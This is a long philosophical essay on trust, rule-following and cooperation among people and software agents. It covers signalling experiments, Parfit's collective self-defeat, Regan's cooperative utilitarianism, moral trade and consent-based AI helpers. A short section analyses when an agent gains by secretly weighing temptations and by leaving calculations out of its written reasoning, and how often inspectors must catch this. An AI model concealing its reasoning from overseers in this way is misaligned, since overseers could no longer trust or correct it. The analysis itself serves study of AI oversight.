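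A replication of the original finding also failed. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated one central result from each of 26 online experiments, and 54% of the results held up. A replication atlas published by FORRT lists Jordan's experiment among the failures. Because the replication tested only one result from Jordan's article, it does not settle all of the article's claims. Together with the larger experiment by Engeler and Raihani, the failure suggests that people do calculate less when observed but gain little trust by doing so.

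A signal also loses value once people know that it brings rewards. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, had participants divide money with another person before a game of trust. Only some knew in advance that their division might affect whether others trusted them. Others placed more trust in a generous participant when that participant had not known this and when they could be sure that the generous division had happened. When participants could describe their own division, those who had been mean lied about it and then proved untrustworthy.

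### People who refuse to sacrifice one to save several

Other experiments measure how much people trust someone after learning how that person would resolve a moral dilemma. The usual dilemma is whether to kill one person to stop a runaway trolley that would kill several. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett report five such studies in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016). Participants judged people who refused to kill the one person to be more moral and trustworthy than people who agreed to, and trusted them more in economic games.

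But a person who refuses to kill one to save five knows the numbers, because the dilemma states them. In the envelope game, this corresponds to looking and then cooperating. If B leaves every agent that looks, B treats this agent no better than one that looks and defects. Participants may simply have preferred a partner who seemed less likely to sacrifice them, however that partner reached the decision.

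They may also have expected too much of rule-followers. Valerio Capraro and colleagues (2018) found that people who make deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are. If partners trust rule-followers because of this mistaken expectation, they will lose by it and have reason to stop, whereas in the envelope game B's trust is correct and can last.

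### Predictability

People might value rule-followers because their conduct is easy to predict, whether or not they calculate. Predictability is not enough, since an agent that always defects is perfectly predictable. A partner needs confidence that the agent will cooperate in circumstances the partner cannot observe.

Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, model how strict rules make defection easier to recognize. Their example is two flatmates who share the cleaning. If each cleans when it seems reasonable, Bob cannot tell whether Alice skipped her turn because she was overwhelmed with work or because she was lazy. If the rule is that Alice cleans every Sunday whatever happens, Bob knows she has defected whenever she skips one.

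In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common good. Contributing usually takes 0.5 from the contributor and gives others 0.75, but one time in five a hardship raises the contributor's loss to 2, which is more than others gain. Observers see who contributed but cannot verify hardship, so they mistake a shirker for a hardship case with probability ε. New partners then decide whether to trust each person. Trusting someone means giving up 1 and receiving 2 if that person reciprocates, so it is worthwhile only if at least half of the people trusted reciprocate. The more patient half of people reciprocate to keep their reputation.

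Suppose patience is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.4. If partners accept excuses, only 30% of the people who seem to have one will reciprocate, because many are shirkers. Trusting them loses money, so the flexible rule fails. If partners instead trust only people who contribute, whatever their excuse, 70% of those they trust will reciprocate and the rigid rule survives. But under the rigid rule, the most patient third of people contribute even in hardship, and each time they lose 1.25 more than others gain.

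Lie-Panis and colleagues also find conditions in which the flexible rule does better. When people are patient and excuses are hard to fake, as among close friends, partners can safely make exceptions. Rigid rules should be more common among strangers. They present no new data, and their model limits the ambiguity to a single decision at the start.

In the envelope game B watches how A decides, but under a rigid rule B needs to know only whether A complied. B should then be as willing to partner with an agent that considered every cost before complying as with one that never thought about it. Engeler and Raihani's results fit this explanation better than the envelope game, since observers responded strongly to whether someone had helped and only slightly, if at all, to whether that person had checked the cost.

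### The far-sighted consequentialist

A consequentialist can accept both models. In the envelope game, A keeps the envelope shut because this earns it 5, so its decision not to calculate rests on weighing outcomes. Lie-Panis and colleagues similarly suggest that people may treat a rule as absolute because they sense that strict compliance best sustains cooperation in the long run. On this view, a far-sighted consequentialist would acquire the rule-follower's habit and be trusted as much.

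The two agents would still behave differently in some cases. If the rare temptation rose from 20 to 40, the average temptation would be 5.8. Loyalty is worth only 5 to a self-interested A, so it would defect without opening the envelope. An agent bound by a constraint would stay loyal unless the gain outweighed its objection to defecting. If someone else told A that today's temptation was 20, a self-interested A would also defect, unless it had somehow made itself unable to. The constraint gives the other agent a reason to cooperate even when it knows the temptation.

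The consequentialist also has a motive to look in secret. Hoffman and colleagues assume that an agent cannot look while appearing not to, and they think this realistic for people, who give themselves away by hesitating or asking questions. If B notices a look only with probability *m*, A's expected payoff from looking once, defecting if it finds the 20 and otherwise cooperating as before is

0.9 × [1 + 0.8 × (1 − *m*) × 5] + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 + 3.6(1 − *m*).

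This is more than 5 when *m* is below about 0.42. B must therefore notice at least about two looks in five, or an agent that keeps the habit only for its benefits will drop it.

### Machines whose reasoning others can inspect

If A runs on readable code, B can check whether the size of the temptation affects what A does, which is more useful than checking whether A looked at it. A program that reads the temptation and cooperates at every value is as safe as one that never reads it, so B would lose by rejecting it. Looking is a bad sign in people because others cannot see how they will use the information.

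When B cannot verify A's conduct from its code, A's owner could hide the temptation from A, for example by denying it access to prices or rival offers. B then has to confirm that neither A nor its owner can see this information. Hiding it from A alone does not protect B, because an owner who sees a temptation of 20 can replace a loyal agent or give it new instructions.

An agent's written reasoning, where it exists, is weaker evidence. A calculation may influence the choice without appearing in the text, and an agent that gains trust by leaving calculations out has a reason to do so. In the worked case, reading the text could still sustain cooperation if it exposed at least 42% of looks, but an inspector would have to measure that rate using temptations whose size the inspector already knew.

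Refusing to learn what it could gain by defecting sometimes makes an agent a worse partner, because it then can't know how much its partner would lose. In the envelope game, A's defection harms B by the same amount however much A gains, so A can know the harm without knowing the temptation. But in many commercial dealings, A's gain is B's loss. If A's owner could steal a deposit that B has paid, for example, A can't learn how much B would lose without also learning how much the owner would gain.

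## Whether rule-based morality defeats its own aims

Moral rules can lead to bad results even when everyone follows them perfectly. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that common-sense morality sometimes does worse by its own standards if everyone obeys it than if nobody does. If he was right, the rules themselves cause some failures of cooperation, which better compliance would not prevent.

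### The parents' case

Parfit treats a moral theory as giving each agent certain aims. Common-sense morality asks parents to give some priority to their own children, so it gives each parent a different aim. He calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone follows it successfully, the aims it gives each person are certain to be achieved less well than if no one had followed it successfully. Adams explains in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989) that "directly" means the harm comes from doing what the theory recommends, not from trying and failing or from the character the theory encourages.

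Suppose two parents, A and B, cannot communicate. Each can either give their own child a benefit of 1 or give the other's child a benefit of 2. Each child gets 1 if both parents help their own child, and 2 if both help the other's. If only A helps the other's child, A's child gets nothing and B's gets 3. These are the numbers in the payoff table, so helping one's own child is the dominant choice, and the parents are in the same position as the two charities with different causes. If common-sense morality requires both parents to put their own children first, each child ends up with 1 when both could have had 2.

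Self-interest is self-defeating in the same way, but Parfit did not think this was an objection to it. A theory of individual rationality is like a coach's advice, which need not leave you better off if your opponents follow it too. He held that morality, however, is a collective code meant to settle what all of us ought to do, so it fails by its own standard if universal obedience frustrates everyone's aims.

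A theory that gives everyone the same aim cannot fail in this sense, because agents never have to disobey it to reach the outcome that is best by that aim. If any agent could have improved on that outcome by acting differently, it would not have been the best they could bring about together, so each has done what the theory requires. This reasoning doesn't hold when aims differ. When each child gets 2, each parent could still have raised their own child's benefit to 3, so both parents have disobeyed the theory.

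### Parfit's repair

Giving everyone all of the aims, so that A cares about B's child as much as A's own, would remove the problem. Parfit accepted that his argument does not require this. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, sets out Parfit's more modest revision, which applies only where the ordinary rule is self-defeating. In those cases, everyone should ideally do what better achieves the aims of each. In practice, an agent must do this only if at least *k* agents will, where *k* is the smallest number of cooperators needed for each cooperator's own aims to be better achieved than if nobody had cooperated.

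Suppose ten parents each have one unit, which can either give their own child 1 or go into a fund that gives every child 0.3 per unit contributed. If nobody contributes, each child gets 1, and if everyone does, each gets 3. A contributor's child gets 0.9 if three parents contribute and 1.2 if four do, so four is the smallest number of contributors whose children do better than if nobody contributed, and *k* is 4. A parent who knows that three others will contribute must therefore contribute too, even though their own child then gets 1.2 instead of 1.9.

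With two parents, *k* is 2, and the revised rule is to help the other's child if the other parent will do the same. As with other conditional rules, neither parent has to help if each expects the other not to. The revision therefore permits the better outcome but does not guarantee it.

### Utilitarians who reach the worse outcome

Agents who share a single aim have a similar problem. In *Utilitarianism and co-operation* (1980), Regan set out to resolve an apparent contradiction within utilitarianism. Portmore's *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems* (2013) illustrates the problem with two agents who each have a button. Both agents value the results as follows:

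| | B pushes | B does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **A pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **A does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Act-utilitarianism requires each agent to do whatever has the best consequences given what others do. If B does not push, A acts rightly by not pushing, because that produces 6 rather than 0, and the same is true of B. Both can therefore act rightly and produce 6, when pushing together would have produced 10.

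This does not refute Parfit's argument about shared aims, since two agents who push also both act rightly. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, distinguishes possible from certain self-defeat, and here it is only possible. It also depends on what the agents expect. If A thinks B will push with probability *p*, pushing is worth 10*p* and not pushing is worth 6(1 − *p*), so A should push whenever *p* is above 3/8. Two utilitarians who had no idea what to expect and put the odds at even would both push. They end up with 6 only if each has fairly good reason to think that the other won't push. In the parents' case, by contrast, helping B's child would not make A's child better off, whatever A expected B to do.

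Two agents who followed a rule requiring everyone to play their part in the best possible joint plan would get 10. But an agent who followed this rule with a partner who was not going to push would get 0. Regan wanted an "adaptable" theory, meaning that however many agents satisfy it, their acts produce the best results possible for them as a group, given how everyone else behaves. His cooperative utilitarianism requires each agent to be ready to cooperate, to identify others willing and able to do so, and to play its part in the best plan for that group given what outsiders will do. Two such agents both push, while one who meets a non-cooperator does not push and gets 6.

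Regan's agents cooperate conditionally, but because they share an aim, they avoid the problem of mimicry that troubled Gauthier. An agent who pretended to be ready and then didn't push would get 0, so nobody has a reason to pretend. The agents still need accurate beliefs about each other. Portmore objects that the theory requires these beliefs even of agents who cannot form them, such as an infant who can push a button but cannot think about joint plans. He also objects that it requires agents to use Regan's procedure even if a mad telepath will blow up a department store when they do. Regan, who invented the telepath example, accepted this result because he had also shown that no theory can guarantee the best consequences in every case once the effects of following the theory are counted.

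Altruists who each do their individual best often do worse than altruists who reason as a team. Hayward argues in *Doing Our “Best”?* that utilitarians should therefore treat both individual and team reasons as fundamental.

### Treating an act as fixed

Regan's problem arises because each agent takes the other's act as given. Portmore argues that a consequentialist agent should treat an act as still open if the agent can control it, and otherwise as a fact to be predicted, like the path of a hurricane. He applies this to the agent's own acts as well as other people's.

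In one of Portmore's examples, a driver will lose her job unless she overtakes a slow truck, which she can do safely only by accelerating and changing lanes at the same time. She is so frustrated that she intends to ram the truck instead. If she takes her steering as fixed, she should not accelerate, because accelerating without changing lanes would cause a crash. But she controls her steering as much as her acceleration, so Portmore concludes that she should intend to accelerate and change lanes.

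Portmore's test also applies to later acts. Fullhart discusses a professor who is the best person to comment on a student's paper but knows that he won't get round to it if he accepts. The professor should accept if forming the right intention now would ensure that he writes the comments, and decline if no intention he could form now would last.

Another person's act is usually harder to control. Suppose A wants to cooperate but pushes only if B wants to cooperate too, and B's forehead shows whether B wants to. B doesn't want to cooperate, so A won't push, and an act-utilitarian would tell B not to push either. Portmore disagrees, because B could get both of them to push by wanting to cooperate and intending to push. He therefore holds that the basic duty is to have the right attitudes, and that an act is required only if an agent with those attitudes would perform it.

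This solution relies on the visible forehead. If neither agent could read the other, B's attitudes would have no effect on A, and B would have to treat A's refusal as something B couldn't change. Both could then have the attitudes that Portmore requires and still end up with 6. The philosophers Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen raise a related doubt. According to the preface of *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, edited by Campbell and Torpman (2024), they argue that appeals to a cooperative stance risk replacing the original situation with one in which agents influence each other.

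### Whether every moral theory is self-defeating

Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity*, goes further than Regan and argues that every plausible moral theory is sometimes directly collectively self-defeating. In a stampede, people will get hurt unless everyone stops at once, and everyone would be better off if they did. But anyone who stops alone gets trampled and helps nobody, so each person should keep running. Budolfson thinks this applies to deontologists too, because the runners cause harm together, and one who stops alone only adds another victim.

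Budolfson also has a case for theories with a single shared aim. A thousand people in isolation booths each choose between a safe option and a risky one. If all choose the safe option, each gains 99 units of good, and if all choose the risky one, each gains 100. If their choices differ, those who chose the safe option gain 10 and those who chose the risky one lose 100,000. He argues that because everyone can see how dangerous the risky option is, each person knows the others will play safe and is therefore required to do the same. A universalizing agent would take the risk and lose 100,000.

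The argument is more convincing for selfish people than for impartial ones. A selfish person should take the risk only if they are at least 99.9% sure that all 999 others will, whereas an impartial person, who counts everyone's good equally, should take it if the chance of this is above about 0.2%. This is because playing safe when all the others take the risk would deprive them of about 100 million units in total. Impartial people therefore have much less reason to expect each other to play safe, but if they do expect it, playing safe is still right.

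Budolfson also gives a version in which everyone gains 101 if exactly one person plays safe. If everyone takes the risk, they gain 100 each but all disobey the shared aim, because any one of them could have raised everyone's gain to 101 by playing safe. If everyone plays safe, they all obey and gain 99 each. So universal obedience can turn out worse than universal disobedience even with a shared aim, though it doesn't have to, since everyone also obeys when exactly one person plays safe. Budolfson replies that a theory has to guide people before they choose, and that given what they know about each other at that point, it directs all of them to play safe. He therefore defines self-defeat by how a theory directs people to choose rather than by which combinations of acts would satisfy it.

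A defender of Parfit can keep the original definition, but then shared aims are protected only from self-defeat that is certain. Agents who all want the same thing can still settle on a worse outcome, and Budolfson's cases show that the loss can be large. He acknowledges that his conclusions depend on readers agreeing with him about what people should do in these cases. Someone who thinks each person in the stampede must stop, even if that means dying for nothing, can reject the argument.

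### Whether self-defeat is an objection

Philosophers began responding to Parfit's argument soon after his book appeared, including Mendola (1986) in *Parfit on directly collectively self-defeating moral theories*. Adams doubts that common-sense morality is self-defeating. Parfit had described poor fishermen whose children are each slightly better fed if their own father doesn't limit his catch, but much worse fed if no father limits his. Following Arthur Kuflik, Adams argues that common-sense morality already requires the fishermen to agree on limits if they can, and forbids any of them to exploit the others' restraint. Parfit granted this. In the parents' case, common-sense morality would then already contain the conditional rule that Parfit wanted to add.

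Adams also points out that Parfit's definition is met only if everyone's aims are better achieved under cooperation, as in the payoff table. In most conflicts between loyalty and impartiality, some people's children would gain from greater impartiality and others' would lose. Parfit's argument does not apply to these conflicts, so it does not bring common-sense morality as close to utilitarianism as he suggested.

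Adams also objects to the test of perfect compliance. Nobody expects everyone to follow any moral theory successfully, so he does not see why a theory should have to produce good results if everyone did. He thinks it would be a more serious criticism if teaching and publicly encouraging the theory led to worse results, by the theory's own standards, than encouraging some other code. His objection has less force for software agents, because one developer can install the same rule in every copy.

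Fullhart accepts that some theories are self-defeating but denies that this alone is a reason to reject them. He argues that such a theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. The theory may therefore still be true, but two parents who follow it still leave their children with 1 each. An engineer choosing rules for agents that must cooperate has reason to avoid self-defeating rules, whichever moral theory is correct.

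### Constraints and the aims behind them

Parfit used "aim" broadly enough that a theory that forbids an act gives each agent the aim of never performing it. This covers constraints, which seem to set no aim because they forbid an act, such as lying, without requiring anyone to minimize how often it happens.

Hammerton discusses a case by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau that tests this idea. Charlie and Debbie will each freely kill three children unless someone intervenes. Each has a drug that can prevent one killing if they take it themselves, or two if they give it to the other. If both treat themselves, each kills two children, and if both treat each other, each kills one. If only one treats the other, that person kills three and the other kills none. Subtracting each person's killings from three gives the payoff table. If each aims to kill as few people as possible, both treat themselves,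 and each kills two children instead of one.

Forcehimes and Semrau direct this case against theories that rewrite a constraint as an agent-relative ranking of outcomes. Hammerton replies by building Parfit's revision into the ranking. Each agent ranks being one of at least *k* cooperators above every outcome in which they are not, so Charlie and Debbie should treat each other if each can count on the other. Hammerton denies that this change is arbitrary, partly because it takes account of what people do together, which Parfit thought moral theories wrongly neglect.

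But the original constraint forbids killing, and giving someone a drug is not killing, so the constraint does not determine whom to treat. For a harder test, suppose that A and B will each break three promises next week, and that each can prevent two of the other's breaches by breaking a promise today, perhaps by revealing a secret. If neither does, each breaks three promises in total. If both do, each breaks two. If only A does, A breaks four and B breaks one. Subtracting each total from four gives the payoff table again, but now the constraint, which forbids breaking promises, rules out the cooperative act. If both agents obey it today, each breaks more promises than if both had disobeyed.

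Even so, the constraint is not self-defeating by Parfit's definition, because these agents don't follow it successfully: they obey it today but violate it three times next week. If both obeyed it throughout, neither would break any promises, and its supposed aim would be fully achieved. The same is true of any prohibition that everyone can obey at once by refraining. The example produces a dilemma only if both agents treat their own future violations as fixed. By Portmore's test, they shouldn't do that if a firm resolution now would prevent those violations.

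If no resolution would last, an agent can appeal to Adams's distinction between aiming to act in a certain way and aiming to bring about an outcome. A doctor may aim to do the best for her current patient, even if she foresees that this will leave her without the money for equipment that would help later patients more. Similarly, A can aim not to break this promise without aiming to minimize the total number A breaks. If A has this aim, breaking more promises next week does not mean that the constraint has failed by its own standard, though A may well regret it.

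Parfit's revision is also harder to accept here. Everyone affected in the parents' case gains, so no one can reasonably feel betrayed by the person who was supposed to protect them, as Adams says of such cases. When A reveals a secret so that B will keep two other promises, the person who confided in A loses, and the people who gain may be strangers. If the violations were killings, the revised rule would require A and B each to kill someone as part of a scheme that reduced the number each killed. People accept constraints largely to rule out such schemes.

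### Duties that compete for means

Some duties require action, not just restraint. Suppose A and B have each made several promises that take computing time, and each has one hour. Because their machines differ, A can use its hour to keep either one of its own promises or two of B's, and B can keep either one of its own or two of A's. If each works on its own promises, each has one kept, but if they trade, each has two kept. Parfit noted that deontologists can face cases like this, in which agents who each put their own duties first fulfil fewer of them than they could have.

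Parfit's argument therefore applies to positive duties that give each agent its own aim, such as caring for one's own child, serving one's own client or keeping as many of one's own promises as possible. It applies to a constraint only when someone restates the constraint as an aim to minimize one's own violations. In the parents' case, it doesn't apply to unconditional or universalizing rules, because both require each parent to help the other's child.

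## What agents with different moral rules must have in common

The parents in Parfit's example follow the same theory and differ only in whose child they put first. Agents may also disagree about ethics itself, including what counts as a benefit and which acts are allowed. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) considers what such agents need in common in the extreme case where they live too far apart in the universe ever to communicate. They can only cooperate superrationally, meaning that each furthers the other's values because its own choice is evidence of what similar reasoners will choose.

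### Oesterheld's five conditions

An agent can gain from this kind of cooperation only if it meets five conditions.

1. It cares to some extent about states of the world, and not only about its own mental states or actions.
2. It cares about what happens in the places where other cooperators may be.
3. Other cooperators can work out its values in enough detail.
4. They have some power to further those values.
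5. Everyone does better if all cooperate in this way than if nobody does.

Oesterheld imagines beings that don't meet some of these conditions. The Namuhs care only about their own species, which could not exist under our laws of physics, so nobody here can do anything for them. A queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples each own a hundred tons of steel. Whatever one gives up, the other gains only the same amount, so they have nothing to gain from a compromise. In the payoff table, both agents can gain because a gift is worth 2 to the recipient. If it were worth only 1, two cooperators would each end with the 1 they started with.

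The condition about states of the world seems to exclude a rule-follower that cares only about whether it lies itself, since it gains nothing from what others do. Oesterheld argues that few people are like this. Most people who refuse to kill or lie also want others to kill and lie less, so others can further these people's values by keeping the same rules. Many rules also refer to results, as the rule against murder refers to a death.

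He also cites a survey of philosophers in which 23.6% described their values as consequentialist, while 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44.6% would divert the trolley without calling themselves consequentialists. This suggests that many non-consequentialists care about results when their rules allow it, which is all the condition requires. It doesn't show that they would break their rules for a better result, because many deontologists think that diverting the trolley is permissible.

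### From distant universes to ordinary deals

Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that it gives much guidance even about distant partners, because an agent's choices may correlate much more with those of agents who share its values. If so, superrationality gives agents less reason to cooperate as their moral views diverge. Oesterheld expects this effect to be too weak to matter much, since agents with very different values can reason about decisions in the same way.

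Some of the conditions are easier to meet in ordinary deals. Neighbours can ask each other what they want, so neither has to deduce the other's values from a theory of how minds evolve. But they still need something to offer each other, and the deal must leave both better off. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that some value systems are easier to benefit than others. It suggests a simple rule, which it also recommends for everyday cooperation, that people should help others' values considerably when they give up little by doing so, and shouldn't harm those values for a small gain. The essay acknowledges that the rule is vague. For instance, the rule doesn't settle whether giving up 1 so that someone else gets 2 counts as giving up little.

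Whether an agent will cooperate is also separate from whether it can benefit from cooperation. Suppose A cares only about keeping its own promises, and has promised B an hour of computing time. A provides the hour even though B can do nothing that A values. B can't deter A from defecting either, because A loses nothing it cares about if B defects in return. A therefore cooperates only when its rule requires it, and B can't induce A to cooperate in other cases.

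The ability to benefit from a deal matters most before anyone has promised anything, because an agent that doesn't care how the world turns out has no reason to make a deal unless another duty requires it or someone instructs it to. When an agent acts for an owner, the owner can be the one who wants the benefits, while the agent keeps the promise.

### Plans that both sides permit

A constraint can be modelled as a list of the joint plans that an agent permits. Suppose charities A and B are considering a joint fundraising campaign. Each plan is worth as much to A as to B, by each charity's own ranking.

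| Plan | Worth to each | A permits it | B permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerate the charities' results | 6 | no | yes |
| Accept a tobacco company as sponsor | 5 | yes | no |
| Make an honest appeal without a sponsor | 4 | yes | yes |
| No deal | 1 | yes | yes |

They settle on the honest appeal and get 4 each. Their rules leave each of them with 2 less than the best plan would give, but they still gain 3 by working together. They don't have to agree on why a plan is wrong, just as programs can cooperate without reasoning in the same way.

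Suppose A also refuses to deal with anyone who is willing to exaggerate. B is willing, so A must reject even the honest appeal, and each gets 1. The extra rule leaves each charity with 3 less, a larger loss than the two original rules cause together. It prevents no further exaggeration, because A's first rule had already kept exaggeration out of the campaign.

In general, two agents can make a deal only if there is a plan that both permit and that each ranks above no deal. Two universalizing agents may have no such plan if they disagree about what counts as "doing the same" and each permits only the division that the other rejects. Even when such a plan exists, the agents still have to choose the same one and carry it out.

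The list must specify who does what. If A's rule forbids only lies that A tells, A may accept a plan in which B writes the exaggerated appeal and both get 6. A rule against taking part in anyone's lies would exclude that plan. The strength of the rule matters too. If A's objection to exaggerating subtracted only 1.5 from a plan's value, A would value the first plan at 4.5 and prefer it to the honest appeal.

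Adding plans to the list can make a deal possible. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two people who could achieve more by working on the same project, though each would rather work alone than join the other's. Suppose working alone is worth 1 to each, and working together is worth 3 to the person whose project they choose and 0.8 to the other. Whichever project they choose, one person does worse than by working alone, but tossing a coin to choose is worth 1.9 on average to each. They could also take turns if the opportunity recurred, or the person whose project they chose could give money to the other's favourite charity.

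Adding parties makes it less likely that any plan is acceptable to all of them. If there are three plans, and each party's rules forbid any given plan with a probability of 1/3, independently of the others, then two parties share at least one permitted plan 83% of the time, five parties 35% of the time, and ten parties 5% of the time. Real moral codes overlap more than this, since nearly all forbid murder and theft, so the chances are usually better.

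### Moral trade

Differences in moral views can also make trade possible, which Ord calls moral trade. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and her friend Paul cares about global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

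People with opposed aims can trade as well. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the donations cancel out, both would prefer to send the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Ord points out that both can prefer this even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each then counts the two donations together as $500 for their own side, and prefers $2,000 for Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

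The deal is a prisoner's dilemma if both people would still rather fund their own campaign than Oxfam. Suppose the campaigns are equally effective and each person values a dollar given to Oxfam half as much as a dollar given to their own campaign. In thousands of campaign dollars, the deal is worth 1 to each person if both keep it and 0 if both fund their campaigns. If only one person breaks the deal, that person gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. If they could repeat the deal every year and check each other's receipts, calculated reciprocity would sustain it as long as δ was at least 1/3.

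*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025, early draft) reports a survey of 2,244 Americans about a similar offer. They imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting someone with $100 for the opposite cause. When the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, 86% would have agreed to send both sums to a charity instead. The figure was 73% when the causes were the two sides of the abortion debate. A second survey, of 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, found 83% agreement. The money was imaginary, so fewer people might agree to a real trade.

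Strong partisans accepted the deal less often than moderate ones (78% compared with 88%). Pelc had predicted this because he thought the deal would be less attractive to them. But in his formula the two political donations cancel out, so the gain from the deal depends only on how much a person values the charity. Stronger partisanship does increase the temptation to break the deal, which makes trust more important. In the first survey, distrust of the other person was the most common specific reservation for both kinds of cause.

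### Trading with people whose duties concern only their own acts

If a vegetarian believes that her own duty not to eat meat matters far more than what others eat, she has less to gain from Paul's promise. Ord thinks she would still see some value in it, because someone who avoids meat for the sake of animals presumably cares whether they suffer. His reply would not apply if she had taken a vow of purity and had no concern for animals, since Paul's diet would then be worth nothing to her.

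She could still trade with people who can help her do her own duty. Pelc describes two colleagues, one Jewish and one Christian, who swap shifts so that each can observe their own holy days. The Jewish colleague doesn't care whether the Christian works on Jewish holy days, and vice versa. Pelc doesn't call this moral trade because he reserves the term for deals between people who care how the other behaves. Ord's definition seems to include it, since the colleagues' different religious views make the swap possible. Agents that trade computing time to keep more of their promises benefit in the same way. When a duty takes time or money, other people can offer help with it in a trade, but an agent can usually obey a prohibition without anyone's help.

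An agent with strict rules may have less to gain from moral trade, but it may be easier to trust. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, so Ord suggests that each party could put down a deposit and lose it if caught cheating. In the payoff table, where cheating gains 1, a deposit of more than 10 would deter an agent with only a one-in-ten chance of being caught. A rule against breaking promises can prevent cheating without a deposit. Ord notes that most forms of consequentialism, by contrast, require an agent to break an unenforced deal if nobody's reputation is at stake.

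Victoria also has to believe that Paul would have kept eating meat without the deal. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and deposits don't help with it. If she thinks there was a 40% chance that he would have stopped anyway, his promise is worth only 60% as much to her. People might even start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. If Paul had a strict rule against lying, Victoria could believe what he said about his intentions, though even an honest person may not know what they would have done.

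### Values that are not for sale

Some people refuse to sell certain things at any price. Psychologists describe this refusal as holding a protected or sacred value. Someone who is merely reluctant to sell something will agree once the price is high enough, but someone with a protected value rules out every plan that involves selling it.

Even comparing moral trade to political bargaining can make people less willing to accept it. Before offering the trade in his first survey, Pelc gave some respondents, chosen at random, a short account of how members of Congress trade votes. These respondents were less willing to agree to the trade than those who read about how a bill becomes law, although Pelc had expected the account to make moral trade seem normal. The effect was stronger among people who gave mostly deontological answers to a questionnaire, and it disappeared among those who gave mostly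 consequentialist ones.

Pelc suggests that the account of vote trading made people feel that their sacred values were under threat. He cites experiments published in 2000 by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in which participants reaffirmed their values after such threats. The respondents may simply have disapproved of vote trading. Pelc offered them a swap of donations, so his experiment does not measure how people respond to offers of money for a protected value.

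Apart from this effect, moral outlook made little difference. In the first survey, consequentialists were more open to moral trade, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the second survey found none. Pelc's introduction nevertheless describes them as significantly more open. Objections of principle were still fairly common. When asked for their main reservation, 18% of respondents in the party version and 29% in the abortion version said either that the deal would betray their beliefs or that people should not make deals about such beliefs.

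People sometimes refuse to trade for reasons other than a protected value. *Why People Oppose Trade Institutions* combines survey questions about markets in organs, sexual services and surrogacy with experiments on trade, and links opposition to a reluctance to impose risks on others. People who refuse for that reason might accept a safer version of the deal, while someone who thinks the sale itself is wrong would not.

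Changing the form of a deal can sometimes satisfy people who object to a sale. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2026), in *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, report that support for policies on contested markets depends partly on whether institutions can separate compensation from allocation. For example, a public body could pay donors and then distribute what they give according to need. Ord suggests that moral traders could use a currency that buys only moral services, which might make people less anxious about trading sacred values for ordinary ones.

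### Helping by consent

People can make a deal without understanding each other's values, because each only has to judge whether to accept the offer. An agent that tries to help someone by maximizing that person's values needs to know much more. Oesterheld discusses an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that even small mistakes about human values could be disastrous. For example, an agent that understood everything about human values except boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. Oesterheld thinks human values are less fragile than this, since a world of repetitive happiness would still be much better than a world of suffering.

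An AI system could instead help people only with their informed consent. A household robot would do nothing until it was confident that its owner wanted something done and understood what would follow. It could infer consent as well as ask for it, because otherwise she would have to approve every movement of its arm. If it knew that she liked cream in her coffee, for example, it could add some without asking. It would need more confidence for more important decisions, and it would not count consent she was forced to give.

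The two kinds of help differ most when people are wrong about their own good. For example, a being might hate every moment of its existence but believe that it loves life. A helper that maximized the being's underlying preferences might kill it. A helper that required consent could talk to the being about what it wants, but would not kill it or try to persuade it to die.

A robot that relies on its owner's consent still needs to understand people. It must know what she believes in order to tell whether she is informed, and what she wants in order to tell whether she consents. It must also decide which consequences she needs to know about. A trip to buy bananas will change the weather somewhere in the distant future, and she can consent to the trip without knowing how. But if the robot chose its route to cause hurricanes that would wreck the economy, it would need her consent to that as well.

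One objection to requiring consent is that an AI system that had learned people's values correctly would already respect the autonomy of those who wanted it, so there is no reason to impose autonomy on anyone else. Defenders reply that the requirement is a safeguard in case the system has learned the wrong values, or would manipulate people into having preferences that are easier to satisfy. But a system that had learned the right values could do more good without the safeguard. Critics also point out that a consent requirement limits what a system does without making it want to help. A system that only waited for consent would have no reason to correct its own faults, unlike one that wanted to do what people prefer.

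It is also unclear whose consent the agent needs. Young children and animals can't give informed consent, yet people rightly take them to doctors and vets against their protests. Ord accepts that a moral trade may make things worse by the standards of people who took no part in it. If everyone affected had to consent, a plan would have to be on each person's list of permitted plans, and large groups might seldom have one in common. Asking only the people an action substantially affects would leave more plans available, but agents with different moral rules may disagree about which effects are substantial.

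## Rule-followers in evolving and learning populations

A type of agent can act well by its own moral standards and still die out. Owners replace agents that earn little, people copy neighbours who do well, and animals that find more food leave more offspring. Evolutionary game theory models all three processes by assuming that a type of agent becomes more common when it earns more than other types. Only material payoffs count, so the satisfaction of keeping a rule doesn't help the rule spread.

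### Unconditional cooperators

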